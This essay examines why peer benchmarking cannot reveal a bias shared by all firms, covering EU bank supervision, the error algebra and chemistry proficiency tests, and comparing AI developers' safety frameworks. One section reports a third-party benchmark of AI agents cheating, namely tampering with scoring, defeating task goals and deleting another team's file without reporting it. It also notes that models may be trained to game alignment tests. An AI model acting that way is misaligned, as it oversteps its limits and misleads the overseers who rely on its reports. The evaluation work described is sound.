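# Why peer benchmarking cannot detect industry-wide optimism in risk judgments

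## How supervisors compare firms' risk estimates with those of their peers

Peer benchmarking is a method for checking a firm's risk judgment, which is its own estimate, in numbers or words, of how likely and how bad a harm from its activity is. A supervisor gathers several firms' judgments about the same or similar cases and questions the outliers, the firms whose estimates are far from the middle of the group. Bank supervisors in the European Union are legally required to do this and have done so for roughly a decade. AI developers have more recently begun to publish risk judgments about what their models might help people do, and there is no settled way to check these judgments. This section begins with banks because their record is longer.

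### Why banks estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money (its capital, or "own funds" in EU law), so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. In 1988 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree international rules, tied the required amount to the riskiness of a bank's assets, but nearly every corporate loan carried the same weight. A loan to a solid manufacturer therefore needed as much capital as a loan to a struggling airline. Since the airline paid more interest, the rule gave banks a mild incentive to lend to the airline instead.

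In 2004 the Committee let banks work out the weights with internal models, which are a bank's own statistical models, approved by its supervisor. It reasoned that a bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does, and that tying capital to risk removes the reward for choosing the riskiest loan in a category. Article 77 of the Capital Requirements Directive, in the 2024 amendment published by the Council of the EU, still requires supervisors to encourage banks to make more use of internal models for their trading business. The drawback is that the bank making the estimate gains if it is low.

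For loans, the method is called the internal ratings-based approach. The bank sorts its borrowers into rating grades and gives each grade a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. It bases the PD on the long-run average of yearly default rates, plus a margin for uncertainty. Under the "foundation" version of the approach, regulators set most of the other inputs. Under the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose when a borrower defaults. A formula in the regulations converts these inputs into a risk weight. The loan amount multiplied by this weight gives the loan's risk-weighted assets (RWA), and the bank needs capital of at least 8% of its total RWA, before buffers.

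Suppose two banks each lend €100 million to the same sort of company for two and a half years, and each would lose 45% of a loan if the borrower defaulted. Bank A estimates the PD at 1%. The Basel formula gives a risk weight of about 92%, so the bank has €92 million of RWA and needs about €7.4 million of capital. Bank B estimates the PD at 0.5%, so its risk weight is about 70% and it needs about €5.6 million. Bank B needs a quarter less capital for similar loans only because its PD estimate is lower.

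Large gaps between banks' risk estimates are ordinary. In the European Banking Authority's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (EBA, 2026), banks' average probability of default for large companies under the foundation approach was 0.45% at the 25th percentile and 1.01% at the 75th. Some of that difference reflects real differences in risk, because the banks lend to different companies. Supervisors use the yearly exercise to work out how much.

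### The EBA's yearly exercise

The EBA is the EU agency that writes detailed banking rules and coordinates national supervisors. In 2013 it reported that RWA varied too much from bank to bank for anyone to compare their capital ratios with confidence, and its benchmarking grew out of that concern. According to an EBA press release (2026), the benchmarking aims to find "undue variability", spread good practice and keep competition fair. These aims all concern differences between banks, and supervisors assess the level of the estimates in other ways.

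Every bank with an approved internal ratings model has to take part in the benchmarking exercise. According to *Supervisory Benchmarking Portfolios (SBP)*, a guide from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, banks submit their 31 December figures by 11 April. Collection then continues for months while banks correct faulty submissions. The 2025 exercise covered 99 banks and used data from the end of 2024.

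The main difficulty is finding estimates that are comparable. A bank that lends to Danish homeowners and one that lends to Italian shipyards ought to report different PDs, so a supervisor would learn nothing from comparing them directly. The EBA's cleanest solution is a list of common counterparties, which are named large companies, banks and governments that many lenders have on their books. The list had 13,790 names in the 2021 exercise, according to the EBA's *Results from the 2021 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2022). Each bank reports its RWA and risk estimates for the names it has lent to. If one bank gives a company a PD of 0.3% and another gives the same company 0.9% on the same date, differences between their portfolios cannot explain the gap.

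In 2026 the EBA consulted on lengthening the list by adding the counterparties that banks already report as their large exposures. The Bankenverband (2026), the association of Germany's private banks, objected that this meant cross-referencing two separate sources when the EBA was supposed to be simplifying the exercise.

Most borrowers are too small for any such list. For them the rules rely on what the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/2070* (2016) describes as clustering, which divides each bank's loans into sub-portfolios with roughly similar risks. The sub-portfolios are defined by borrower type, industry, collateral, loan size and the ratio of a mortgage to the value of the house, at three levels of increasing detail. In 2021 banks reported data on up to 39,788 portfolios of "high-default" lending, such as mortgages, consumer credit and loans to small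 firms, and up to 1,592 portfolios of "low-default" lending to governments, other banks, large companies and specialised projects. Defaults in the second group are so rare that a single bank has few of its own to learn from, which makes its PDs harder to estimate and to check.

For trading, two banks almost never hold the same positions, so the EBA defines a set of hypothetical instruments and portfolios, and every participating bank runs its own calculations on them. The banks first report what they think the instruments are worth, so that a supervisor can catch a bank that has misread an instrument before the bank calculates its risk. Forty-three banks took part in the 2025 exercise for internal market-risk models. The EBA's *Final Report on Draft Implementing Technical Standards Amending Benchmarking of Internal Models* (2025) removed the figures produced by those models from the 2026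 exercise and kept only the ones that banks calculate by a standard regulatory method, because the EU had postponed a reform of the trading rules.

The EBA once had a template for hypothetical loans as well. Its *Definition of the Supervisory Benchmarking Portfolios* lists the template as "hypothetical transactions in low default portfolios", but the Bundesbank's current list of credit templates does not include it. The credit comparison now uses loans that banks have actually made.

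For each portfolio with enough reporting banks, the EBA uses the median of the submitted values as the benchmark, so the benchmark comes entirely from the banks under examination. The EBA also measures dispersion, the spread of the estimates around the median, often as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

The EBA sends the results to the national supervisors with a software tool that runs about twenty types of analysis and highlights outliers. For low estimates, a bank attracts attention when the tool flags a material share of one class of its lending, and for high estimates, when a material share lies above the 75th percentile. One of the EBA's stated objectives is to show each bank how its risk assessment compares with those of others.

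The supervisor then fills in a questionnaire for each bank, stating for every class of lending whether the estimates look adequate or deviate from the benchmark, and whether any deviation is justified. The EBA received questionnaires on 87 banks in the 2025 exercise. Common justifications are that only a few of the bank's observations were outliers, or that its business model explains the gap. For example, a lender that takes only the safest customers in a category should estimate a low probability of default.

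The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2016) sets out how supervisors assess outlying risk estimates. Supervisors should treat an extreme value as a reason to understand the model better, not as proof that the model is wrong. They must consult the bank's validation reports, the model's documentation and reports from on-site visits. Among other things, they check whether the bank bought its model from a vendor and whether its data include bad years. For the common counterparties, they check whether banks rank the same borrowers differently or only hold different collateral. If the documents don't explain the result, they send questions, hold interviews or visit the bank. They share their conclusions with the EBA and the other supervisors concerned within three months of receiving the EBA's report.

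The same regulation also brings in evidence about the true level of risk that does not come from the compared firms' own estimates. Supervisors compare a bank's PDs with its recorded default rates, both for the last year and on average over the last five. They also compare its capital with what the standardised approach, a regulator's fixed table of weights, would require. A good result for the European exercise as a whole could depend heavily on this outside evidence, so any assessment of peer benchmarking has to consider the peer comparison separately.

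### What Article 78 requires

Article 78 of the EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, headed *Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*, sets out the legal duty. Under paragraph 4, a supervisor must investigate when particular banks "diverge significantly from the majority of their peers", or when banks' approaches have so little in common that results vary widely. Before taking corrective action, the supervisor must be able to identify clearly that a bank's approach underestimates the capital it needs, and that differences in the underlying risks do not account for this. A supervisor may question a bank whose estimates are far too high, but paragraph 4 gives no ground for correcting them.

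Under paragraph 5, corrections must preserve the purpose of having internal models, and therefore must not lead to "standardisation or preferred methods", create wrong incentives or "cause herd behaviour". Herd behaviour here means firms moving toward one another's estimates for reasons other than better evidence. The drafters evidently saw that a supervisor who questions outliers every year gives each bank a reason to avoid being one.

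Paragraph 4 covers two kinds of disagreement: one bank's estimates differ from the rest, or estimates vary widely across banks. Neither occurs if every bank underestimates the same risk by a similar amount. Paragraph 3 partly addresses this case. Under it, supervisors should pay particular attention to approaches with "particularly high or low diversity", and to significant and systematic underestimation. The Commission's 2016 regulation adds a duty to investigate the reasons for low diversity as well as high. Under these rules, a European supervisor can and should ask why a group of banks agree so closely, but it is less clear what the supervisor could conclude from the peer data.

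The 2024 amendment widened the exercise to cover the loss estimates that banks make for their financial statements, replaced "diversity" with "variability" in paragraph 3, and allowed the EBA to run the comparison every two years once it has covered an approach five times. It did not change paragraph 4, and it changed only the opening words of paragraph 5.

### The counterpart for AI developers

AI developers have no PD, but their judgements about how dangerous a model is play a similar role. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain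 capability thresholds, which describe the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, usually in relation to biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer tests each new model, judges whether it has crossed a threshold and publishes its findings, often alongside the model. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds.

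Firms mostly express these judgments in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction, in the version that METR quoted, was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them. Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young. METR found that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but a score on a biology or hacking test does not give a probability of harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. Readers of the resulting reports learn whether a model gives meaningful help to a novice, but rarely how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is.

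A supervisor who tried to repeat the EBA's exercise on these documents would have no median to calculate. The developers also use different baselines. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. The supervisor could still read the reports side by side and question any developer whose conclusion about a similar model stands out. Disagreement about the same case is useful, whether the estimates are numbers or words, because at least one of the firms must be wrong and the supervisor knows whom to ask. Agreement is harder to interpret. Ninety banks with PDs close together may each have found the right answer from their own records, or they may all have relied on the same few good years. The same doubt applies when a dozen developers all place their newest models below the danger threshold.

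## The case for comparing firms with one another

The best argument for peer benchmarking is that a supervisor can find an error without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows the true chance that an airline will default next year, and even the outcome reveals little, since a borrower with a 1% probability of default does sometimes default. But if two banks' estimates of that chance differ widely, the supervisor can see now that at least one of them is wrong.

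The EBA came to this position partly by elimination. Under Article 78, supervisors look for banks that hold too little capital compared with some outside yardstick. The obvious candidate was the standardised approach's fixed table of weights. According to the EBA's *Technical advice on benchmarking pursuant to Article 78(9) CRD* (2015), most banks and several national supervisors objected that the table does too little to separate safe borrowers from risky ones, but none of them proposed a better yardstick. The EBA kept the table as a reference for loans, but concluded that peer comparison and backtesting, which compares past estimates with actual outcomes, suited the job better.

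### What a comparison can do

Backtesting needs defaults, and the safest borrowers rarely default. Suppose a bank lends to 100 large companies and gives each a PD of 0.1%. If that estimate is right, the bank has about a 61% chance of seeing no defaults over five years. If the true PD is three times as high, the chance is still about 22%. Five years without a default is therefore weak evidence for the lower figure, and weaker still because real defaults cluster in bad years. Peer comparison works best for these borrowers because of the list of common counterparties. Household and small-business loans are harder to compare, but they produce enough defaults for backtesting to work, so the two methods complement each other fairly well.

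Comparison also helps against a bank that understates its risks so that it can hold less capital. A supervisor who examines one bank's model in isolation knows the model and its data much less well than the bank's staff, who can usually find a plausible reason for any single modelling choice. They have a harder time explaining why their choices keep producing lower estimates than other banks report for the same companies. A bank that expects this comparison has less reason to understate its risks, although this deterrent effect is hard to measure.

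Among the arguments for peer comparison, banks care most directly about fair competition. In the earlier example, two banks needed €7.4 million and €5.6 million of capital for similar €100 million loans. If capital costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the second bank saves roughly €145,000 a year and can charge about 0.15 percentage points less interest than the first. If that advantage comes from an optimistic PD, the first bank loses customers because it estimated risk more carefully.

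This argument holds even if all the banks that use internal models estimate risk too low, provided their estimates are too low by the same amount. Those banks still compete on equal terms with one another, though not with banks that rely on the fixed table. According to the EBA, in June 2025 the largest institutions used internal models for 57.6% of their lending and smaller banks used them for 13.3%.

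Benchmarking takes little work per model, but the full exercise is large. In 2015 the EBA called a full yearly exercise "a major endeavour" and worried that covering every bank and every portfolio each year would produce more information than supervisors could use. Still, an inspection team can examine only one bank at a time, while a common template covers about a hundred banks and helps the supervisor decide where to send the team. Pooling data across countries also helps national supervisors because, as the EBA pointed out, a national authority usually has too few banks to judge whether their estimates are unusually spread out or unusually close together.

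### What the credit exercise finds

The EBA reports that in the 2025 exercise, supervisors judged an average of almost half of the estimates they assessed to be adequate. In several portfolios, they concluded that around 10–13% of estimates deviated toward too little risk without justification. Unjustified deviations toward too much risk rarely exceeded 5%.

One would expect that imbalance if some banks estimate low to save capital. But the peer comparison alone can't produce it, because the benchmark is the median, and as many estimates lie below the median as above it. The imbalance appears only after supervisors separate the deviations they accept from the ones they don't. Supervisors may also add to it by focusing on low estimates, since Article 78 gives them little reason to challenge a cautious bank.

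Peer benchmarking seems mostly not to have brought these low estimates to light. The EBA also asked supervisors how they had used the data, and the most common response, at 49%, was that they had "not used" the results to identify new potential underestimation. Another 23% of responses described two kinds of ancillary use, which leaves at most 28% in which the comparison could have turned up a new problem.

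According to the EBA, supervisors were in many cases already dealing with the underestimation, through existing measures or its roadmap for internal models. The roadmap, begun in 2016, sets common rules on matters such as what counts as a default and how to estimate a PD. The EBA's explanation is plausible because banks were supposed to finish most of the changes by January 2022, but some will finish only during 2026, so a supervisor could easily recognise a flagged model as one already under repair. The EBA still regards the results as a useful complement to other supervision. A defender could add that the exercise should produce fewer surprises after a decade, and that the spread of banks' PDs has narrowed in several types of lending since 2015. Even so, the 2025 figures are consistent with benchmarking mostly confirming what supervisors have learned by other means.

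An earlier exercise had more visible consequences. *EU banks punished over lowball credit risk estimates*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that European authorities judged almost one in six participating banks to have flawed credit models that underestimated their capital requirements. Seventeen banks faced follow-up inspections, and two of them faced capital add-ons, which are extra requirements that a supervisor imposes on a single bank. The rules treat an extreme estimate as a reason to look more closely, so the exercise served its purpose by prompting inspections at 17 banks, even though only two faced add-ons.

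### The results for trading

Trading offers the best conditions for comparing banks, because they all calculate the risk of the same hypothetical positions. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 105 instruments and includes banks from 13 countries. The EBA measures dispersion as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles divided by their sum. If the bank at the 25th percentile reports a risk of 86 and the bank at the 75th reports 114, the dispersion is 28 divided by 200, or 14%.

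That was the average for value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. Stressed value at risk, which repeats the calculation with data from a crisis period, had an average dispersion of 27%, which means the bank at the 75th percentile reports about 1.7 times as much risk as the bank at the 25th. For the incremental risk charge, which covers losses from defaults and credit downgrades among the issuers of traded debt, the dispersion was 43%, and the ratio is about 2.5. The banks disagreed this much about identical positions, so differences between customers can't explain any of the dispersion.

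The EBA could also trace some of the causes. Banks may choose their own crisis period for the stressed calculation, and the figures tended to be closer together among banks that had chosen 2008–2009. The EBA then recalculated value at risk by a single method, using the daily profits and losses that the banks had submitted. This generally reduced the dispersion but did not eliminate it, so the choice of method can't explain all of it. The EBA also calculated the ratio of each bank's stressed figure to its ordinary one. The average was about 2.1, but some ratios were so odd that the EBA could explain them only as errors.

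Some of the differences between banks in the exercise come from confusion about the exercise itself. The dispersion in banks' valuations of foreign-exchange instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% a year later, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to book currency forwards. Such clarifications improve the comparison without making any bank safer.

The EBA reports that banks and supervisors have satisfactorily justified most of the dispersion, and it expects supervisors to investigate the few unexplained outliers. Justification is a fairly low bar, because a bank can justify a low figure by citing a mild crisis period that it chose and its supervisor approved, whether or not the figure is a good guide to its losses.

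### The case for comparing AI developers

For AI developers, the argument for comparison has so far been more about practices than about estimates. If one company sells a model with strong safeguards, a competitor will struggle to argue that those safeguards are impossible or would ruin the business. A regulator with little technical staff can use the most careful firm as evidence of what is feasible. The nonprofit SaferAI concludes in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers could improve substantially by adopting their peers' leading practices, though it also considers core parts of risk management underdeveloped across the industry.

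Comparison can also expose laggards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six developers' scores, out of 1, on safety tests run by Stanford researchers. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.98 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. Every model scored at least 0.92 on the other four tests, so those tests alone would have shown little difference between the companies.

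Both examples leave out the developers' own risk judgments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that when a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training only taught the model to game them.

The safety-testing company Gray Swan has tried to avoid both problems by running its own tests on different companies' models and keeping the test items private, so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested twenty models this way, scoring each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

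*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

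| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in the table. The feasibility argument is most convincing here, because a developer whose agent cheats in more than half of its runs can't plausibly say that all agents behave this way when another agent cheats in fewer than 1 in 100. Google has models both at the bottom of the table and much higher up, so the company may already have the remedy.

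The finer ranking deserves less trust. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact place among the leaders is uncertain. The order also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the developers it ranks are also its potential customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them private testing before release, including scores against peer models.

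The EBA's exercise compares estimates that the banks made themselves, while Gray Swan's tracker measures the models' behaviour directly. An agent ideally never cheats, so the tracker's scale also has a reference point, and readers can see how far even the best model falls short. PDs have no such reference point, because the right PD for a company is above zero by an unknown amount.

### Limits that the defenders accept

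In its 2015 advice, the EBA supported regular peer benchmarking as a key supervisory tool. Nobody had yet run an exercise under Article 78, so it was drawing on its earlier studies of differences between banks. It said that supervisors should not rely on benchmarking alone, that benchmarking does not always give a clear answer, and that supervisors always need to apply judgment. It thought the primary evidence on whether a difference in RWA is correct should be the bank's own validation results, especially backtesting.

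It also accepted that two banks can hold the same loans and rightly report different risks. A bank that phones a customer in the first week after a missed payment will lose less than one that waits 120 days. A supervisor who pushed their estimates closer together would make at least one of them less accurate.

The Commission asked the EBA whether to extend benchmarking to the models that some banks used for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud, system failures and lawsuits. The EBA advised against it in the near term. Banks have no common borrower to compare for these losses, so the EBA would have had to give every bank the same invented loss history, five to ten years long, and the same imagined precautions. Each bank would then have calculated its capital for an organisation quite unlike itself, and the EBA doubted that the results would be meaningful. Only about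 30 institutions in the EU used such models, and the Basel Committee was already reviewing the rules.

AI developers' judgments about catastrophic harm resemble judgments about operational risk more than judgments about corporate loans. There are few developers, their precautions are built into how each one works, and they have no shared list of cases. A regulator could create common cases by giving every developer the same test scenarios, much as Gray Swan does. That would make the test results comparable, but each developer would still have to judge what its result means for the chance of a catastrophe.

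Defenders of peer benchmarking therefore claim only that it identifies firms whose estimates differ from the rest, so that someone can find out why. They do not claim that the median is right, and a bank whose estimates sit at the median will pass the comparison whatever the true level of risk. To check the estimates against outcomes, the EBA's 2025 credit report also compares banks' estimated probabilities of default with ten years of actual defaults.

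## Why a comparison among peers cannot show an error they all share

A few lines of algebra show what a supervisor could learn from the banks' estimates alone about an error that all the banks share.

### The error model

Each firm's estimate has three parts. Let T be the true risk. Let b be the shared bias, the part of the error that all the firms have in common, which is negative if the firms are too optimistic. Let eᵢ be the individual error of firm i, the part that differs from firm to firm and averages out to roughly zero across a large group. Firm i then reports

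xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

A supervisor who compares firm i with firm j subtracts one report from the other:

xᵢ − xⱼ = (T + b + eᵢ) − (T + b + eⱼ) = eᵢ − eⱼ

The true risk T and the shared bias b cancel. They also cancel when a firm is compared with the median, because every report, including the median, contains T + b. Firm i's distance from the median therefore depends only on the individual errors. Outlier flags, rankings, standard deviations and gaps between percentiles depend only on such differences, so they are the same whether b is zero or very large.

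The supervisor also sees the level of the reports, but that level depends only on the sum T + b, so it does not reveal the bias. A true PD of 2.0% with a shared bias of −0.8 percentage points produces the same reports as a true PD of 1.2% with no shared bias. As more firms take part, their individual errors average out and the supervisor can estimate the sum more accurately, but no number of firms is enough to separate T from b.

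Suppose five banks lend to the same company and report PDs of 0.6%, 1.1%, 1.2%, 1.3% and 1.9%. The table shows, in percentage points, each bank's distance from the median and its error under two assumptions about the true PD.

| Bank | Reported PD | Distance from median | Error if the true PD is 1.2% | Error if the true PD is 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0.6% | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Bank 2 | 1.1% | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
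| Bank 3 | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Bank 4 | 1.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Bank 5 | 1.9% | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The supervisor sees the reports and their distances from the median, and would question Bank 1 and Bank 5. If the true PD is 1.2%, those are the right banks to question. If it is 2.0%, only Bank 5 is nearly right, and the three banks that pass are wrong by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The supervisor would be right to question Bank 1 in both cases, but if the true PD is 2.0%, moving to the median would still leave Bank 1's estimate 0.8 points too low.

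The group would not look alarming, because the EBA's measure of dispersion comes to 8%, well below the 14% average for value at risk. Yet if the true PD is 2.0%, a bank at the median has too little capital. For the €100 million loan in the earlier example, the Basel formula requires about €7.9 million of capital at a PD of 1.2% and about €9.2 million at 2.0%.

### What more banks add

A margin of error for the group's average cannot reveal a shared error, because the textbook formula assumes that the banks' errors are independent and average zero. That means assuming b is zero, which is what the supervisor wanted to check. The five reports average 1.22%, and the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.8%. This seems to rule out a true PD of 2.0%, but the conclusion depends on b being zero.

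More banks would narrow the interval without making it more trustworthy. To see how much they add, we can treat the shared bias as an unknown that varies by loan type or period. The banks' errors are then correlated, so when one bank's estimate is too low, the others' tend to be too low as well. The correlation, r, is the share of the variance in a bank's error that comes from the shared bias. If the shared and individual parts of the error are typically the same size, r is 0.5.

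When n banks are equally accurate and each pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if their errors were independent. The n banks are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten banks with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The table shows this effective number for groups of different sizes, including the 99 banks in the EBA's 2025 credit exercise.

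| Correlation between errors | 5 banks | 10 banks | 99 banks | Limit for any number of banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 99 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between banks' errors is r, a group of any size gives no more information than 1/r independent banks, so even a modest correlation of 0.1 limits the group to the equivalent of ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

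The supervisor can't estimate r from the reports alone either. The spread between banks reflects only their individual errors, so for a given overall accuracy, the reports are closer together when r is higher. The group therefore looks most reliable when each extra bank adds the least information. Estimating r requires a set of past cases whose true values became known.

### What agreement is worth

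How far a supervisor should trust agreement among firms depends on how they came to agree. Suppose any one method of estimating a PD has a 30% chance of giving a figure that is much too low and a 70% chance of giving one that is about right. If five banks each use their own records and methods, the chance that all five figures are too low is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%. The chance that all five are about right is about 17%. So if all five agree, the odds are about 70 to 1 that their figures are about right.

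Now suppose all five banks bought the same model from one vendor. The supervisor will see five matching PDs whether the model is right or wrong, so the chance that their figure is much too low is still 30%. Real banks fall somewhere in between, because they keep separate records but lived through the same economy and follow the same regulations.

In slides on combining results from several laboratories, Koepke says one must assume that the laboratories are chosen and understood well enough to justify a belief that their results centre roughly on the true value. That belief has to rest on knowledge of the laboratories and their methods, because the results themselves can't justify it.

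An identity that holds for any set of estimates makes the point more precise:

(average estimate − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − variance of the estimates

The left side is the squared error of the group's average. The right side is the average squared error of the individual banks minus the variance of their reports. The supervisor can calculate only the variance. For the five banks it is about 0.17 squared percentage points, whatever the true PD is. If the true PD is 1.2%, the banks' average squared error is also about 0.17, so the group's average is almost exactly right. If the true PD is 2.0%, the average squared error is 0.78. Subtracting 0.17 leaves 0.61, and the square root of that is the error in the group's average, about 0.78 percentage points.

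The identity also shows how much converging would reduce the banks' error. Suppose all five moved to their average of 1.22%. If the true PD is 1.2%, this would eliminate nearly all their error. If it is 2.0%, their average squared error would fall from 0.78 to 0.61, leaving 78% of it. The EBA reports that the spread of banks' PDs has narrowed in several types of lending since 2015, but a supervisor can't tell from the narrowing alone whether the banks' average is close to the true PD or well below it.

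### What the spread can reveal

Disagreement among firms sets a minimum for their errors but no maximum. If two firms' estimates differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more, whatever the true value is. Bank 1 and Bank 5 differ by 1.3 points, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.65 points or more. For the whole group, the identity implies that the average squared error can't be smaller than the variance, so the banks' root-mean-square error is at least 0.42 points.

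Disagreement among peers sets a minimum on their error, and that minimum is often enough to discredit a claim to precision. Youden, in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had calculated. The calculated errors were clearly far too small, and seeing this did not require knowing the true value.

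Estimates can also be suspiciously close together. If the true PD is 1.2% and a bank has watched 1,000 borrowers for a year, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.34 points from chance alone. If five such banks all have estimates within 0.05 points of one another, they are almost certainly relying on something besides their own records. European supervisors must investigate unusually low diversity, and this test would give them a way to recognise it. They would still have to find out whether the banks' shared figure was right.

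Schaefer (2007), in *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance*, applied the same reasoning to the distance of the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy that astronomers use to help measure greater distances. Before 2001, published values ranged from about 18.1 to 18.8 on astronomers' logarithmic scale. In 2001 a prominent team using the Hubble Space Telescope adopted 18.50, with an uncertainty of 0.10. Of the 31 papers published after 2002, all but one came within 0.10 of that value. In 21, the result was within half its own stated error of 18.50, where chance would predict about 12. Schaefer put the probability of such a mismatch at 0.23%.

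He considered whether the papers had reused the same data, but the largest group, 13 papers that relied on one type of star, overlapped very little. So either astronomers had selected or adjusted their results to be near 18.50, or they had overstated their errors by a factor of about two. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that 18.50 is wrong. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a similar case, in which physicists measured a ratio of electrical units that they expected to equal one. Given the stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the results would fall so close to one.

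The algebra has so far assumed that every firm shares the bias equally. If firm i has only a fraction kᵢ of it, the report becomes xᵢ = T + kᵢb + eᵢ, and the difference between two firms now includes (kᵢ − kⱼ)b, so the spread gives some information about the bias. Suppose one bank's records come entirely from boom years and it reports a PD of 1.0%, while another bank's records are half from boom years and it reports 1.5%. If their individual errors are small, a bank with no boom years in its records would report about 2.0%.

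A supervisor needs to know the make-up of each bank's records to do this calculation. Without it, the supervisor sees two banks half a point apart and cannot judge whether optimism or chance explains the gap, or which bank is closer to the truth. EU rules do tell supervisors to check whether an outlier's data include bad years, so they can sometimes get part of this information. Even then, any bias that both banks share equally stays in the 2.0%.

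Bias can also be proportional. PDs can't go below zero, and a model flaw is more likely to cut every estimate by, say, half than to subtract the same number of points from each. Suppose the five banks would have reported 1.2%, 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.6% and 3.8% without the flaw. Halving each figure gives the reports in the table. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.2, so the biased banks appear to agree more closely than unbiased ones would.

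Taking logarithms turns a common factor into a common added term, which drops out of every difference, as before. The ratio of one bank's PD to another's does not depend on the factor either, so Bank 5's reported PD is about 3.2 times Bank 1's with or without the flaw. The EBA's dispersion measure is also a ratio, and it is 8% in both cases. An additive bias would change that measure, because optimism would shrink the sum of the two percentiles in its denominator. But the supervisor could not detect the change, because it never sees the unbiased figures.

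All these results assume that the supervisor knows nothing about the level of risk except what the firms report. They no longer hold if the supervisor has evidence about the level from any other source, which we can call an outside anchor. If about 2% of similar companies have defaulted each year over a long period, the supervisor can see that a median of 1.2% is probably too low and that Bank 5 deserves praise. The anchor can be fairly crude, as long as it can distinguish the possibilities that matter.

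Even without outside data, a median estimate of 1.2% can't be more than 1.2 percentage points too high, because a probability can't be negative. It can be too low by far more than that, so this bound limits only shared pessimism. A supervisor may also reasonably suspect optimism because low estimates reduce the capital banks must hold, but that suspicion comes from knowing the banks' incentives, and the comparison adds nothing to it.

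### Laboratories that check one another

Analytical chemists have faced the same problem in proficiency tests, which check whether laboratories measure accurately. An organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, and each reports a measurement, such as the amount of lead. To calculate a laboratory's z-score, the organiser subtracts an "assigned value", the best available estimate of the right answer, from its result and divides the difference by a standard deviation that represents acceptable error. Scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, and scores below −3 or above 3 call for action.

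The organiser can get the assigned value from outside the group, by adding a known amount of lead to a clean sample, buying a certified reference material or paying a reference laboratory. Or the organiser can use the consensus of the participants' own results. Thompson et al. (2006), in the international protocol for these tests in chemistry, say that consensus is the most widely used method because there is seldom a cost-effective alternative. They warn that if all the laboratories are biased, the assigned value will be biased too, and the organiser may be slow to notice. They also warn that if most laboratories are biased, those that are right may receive extreme scores.

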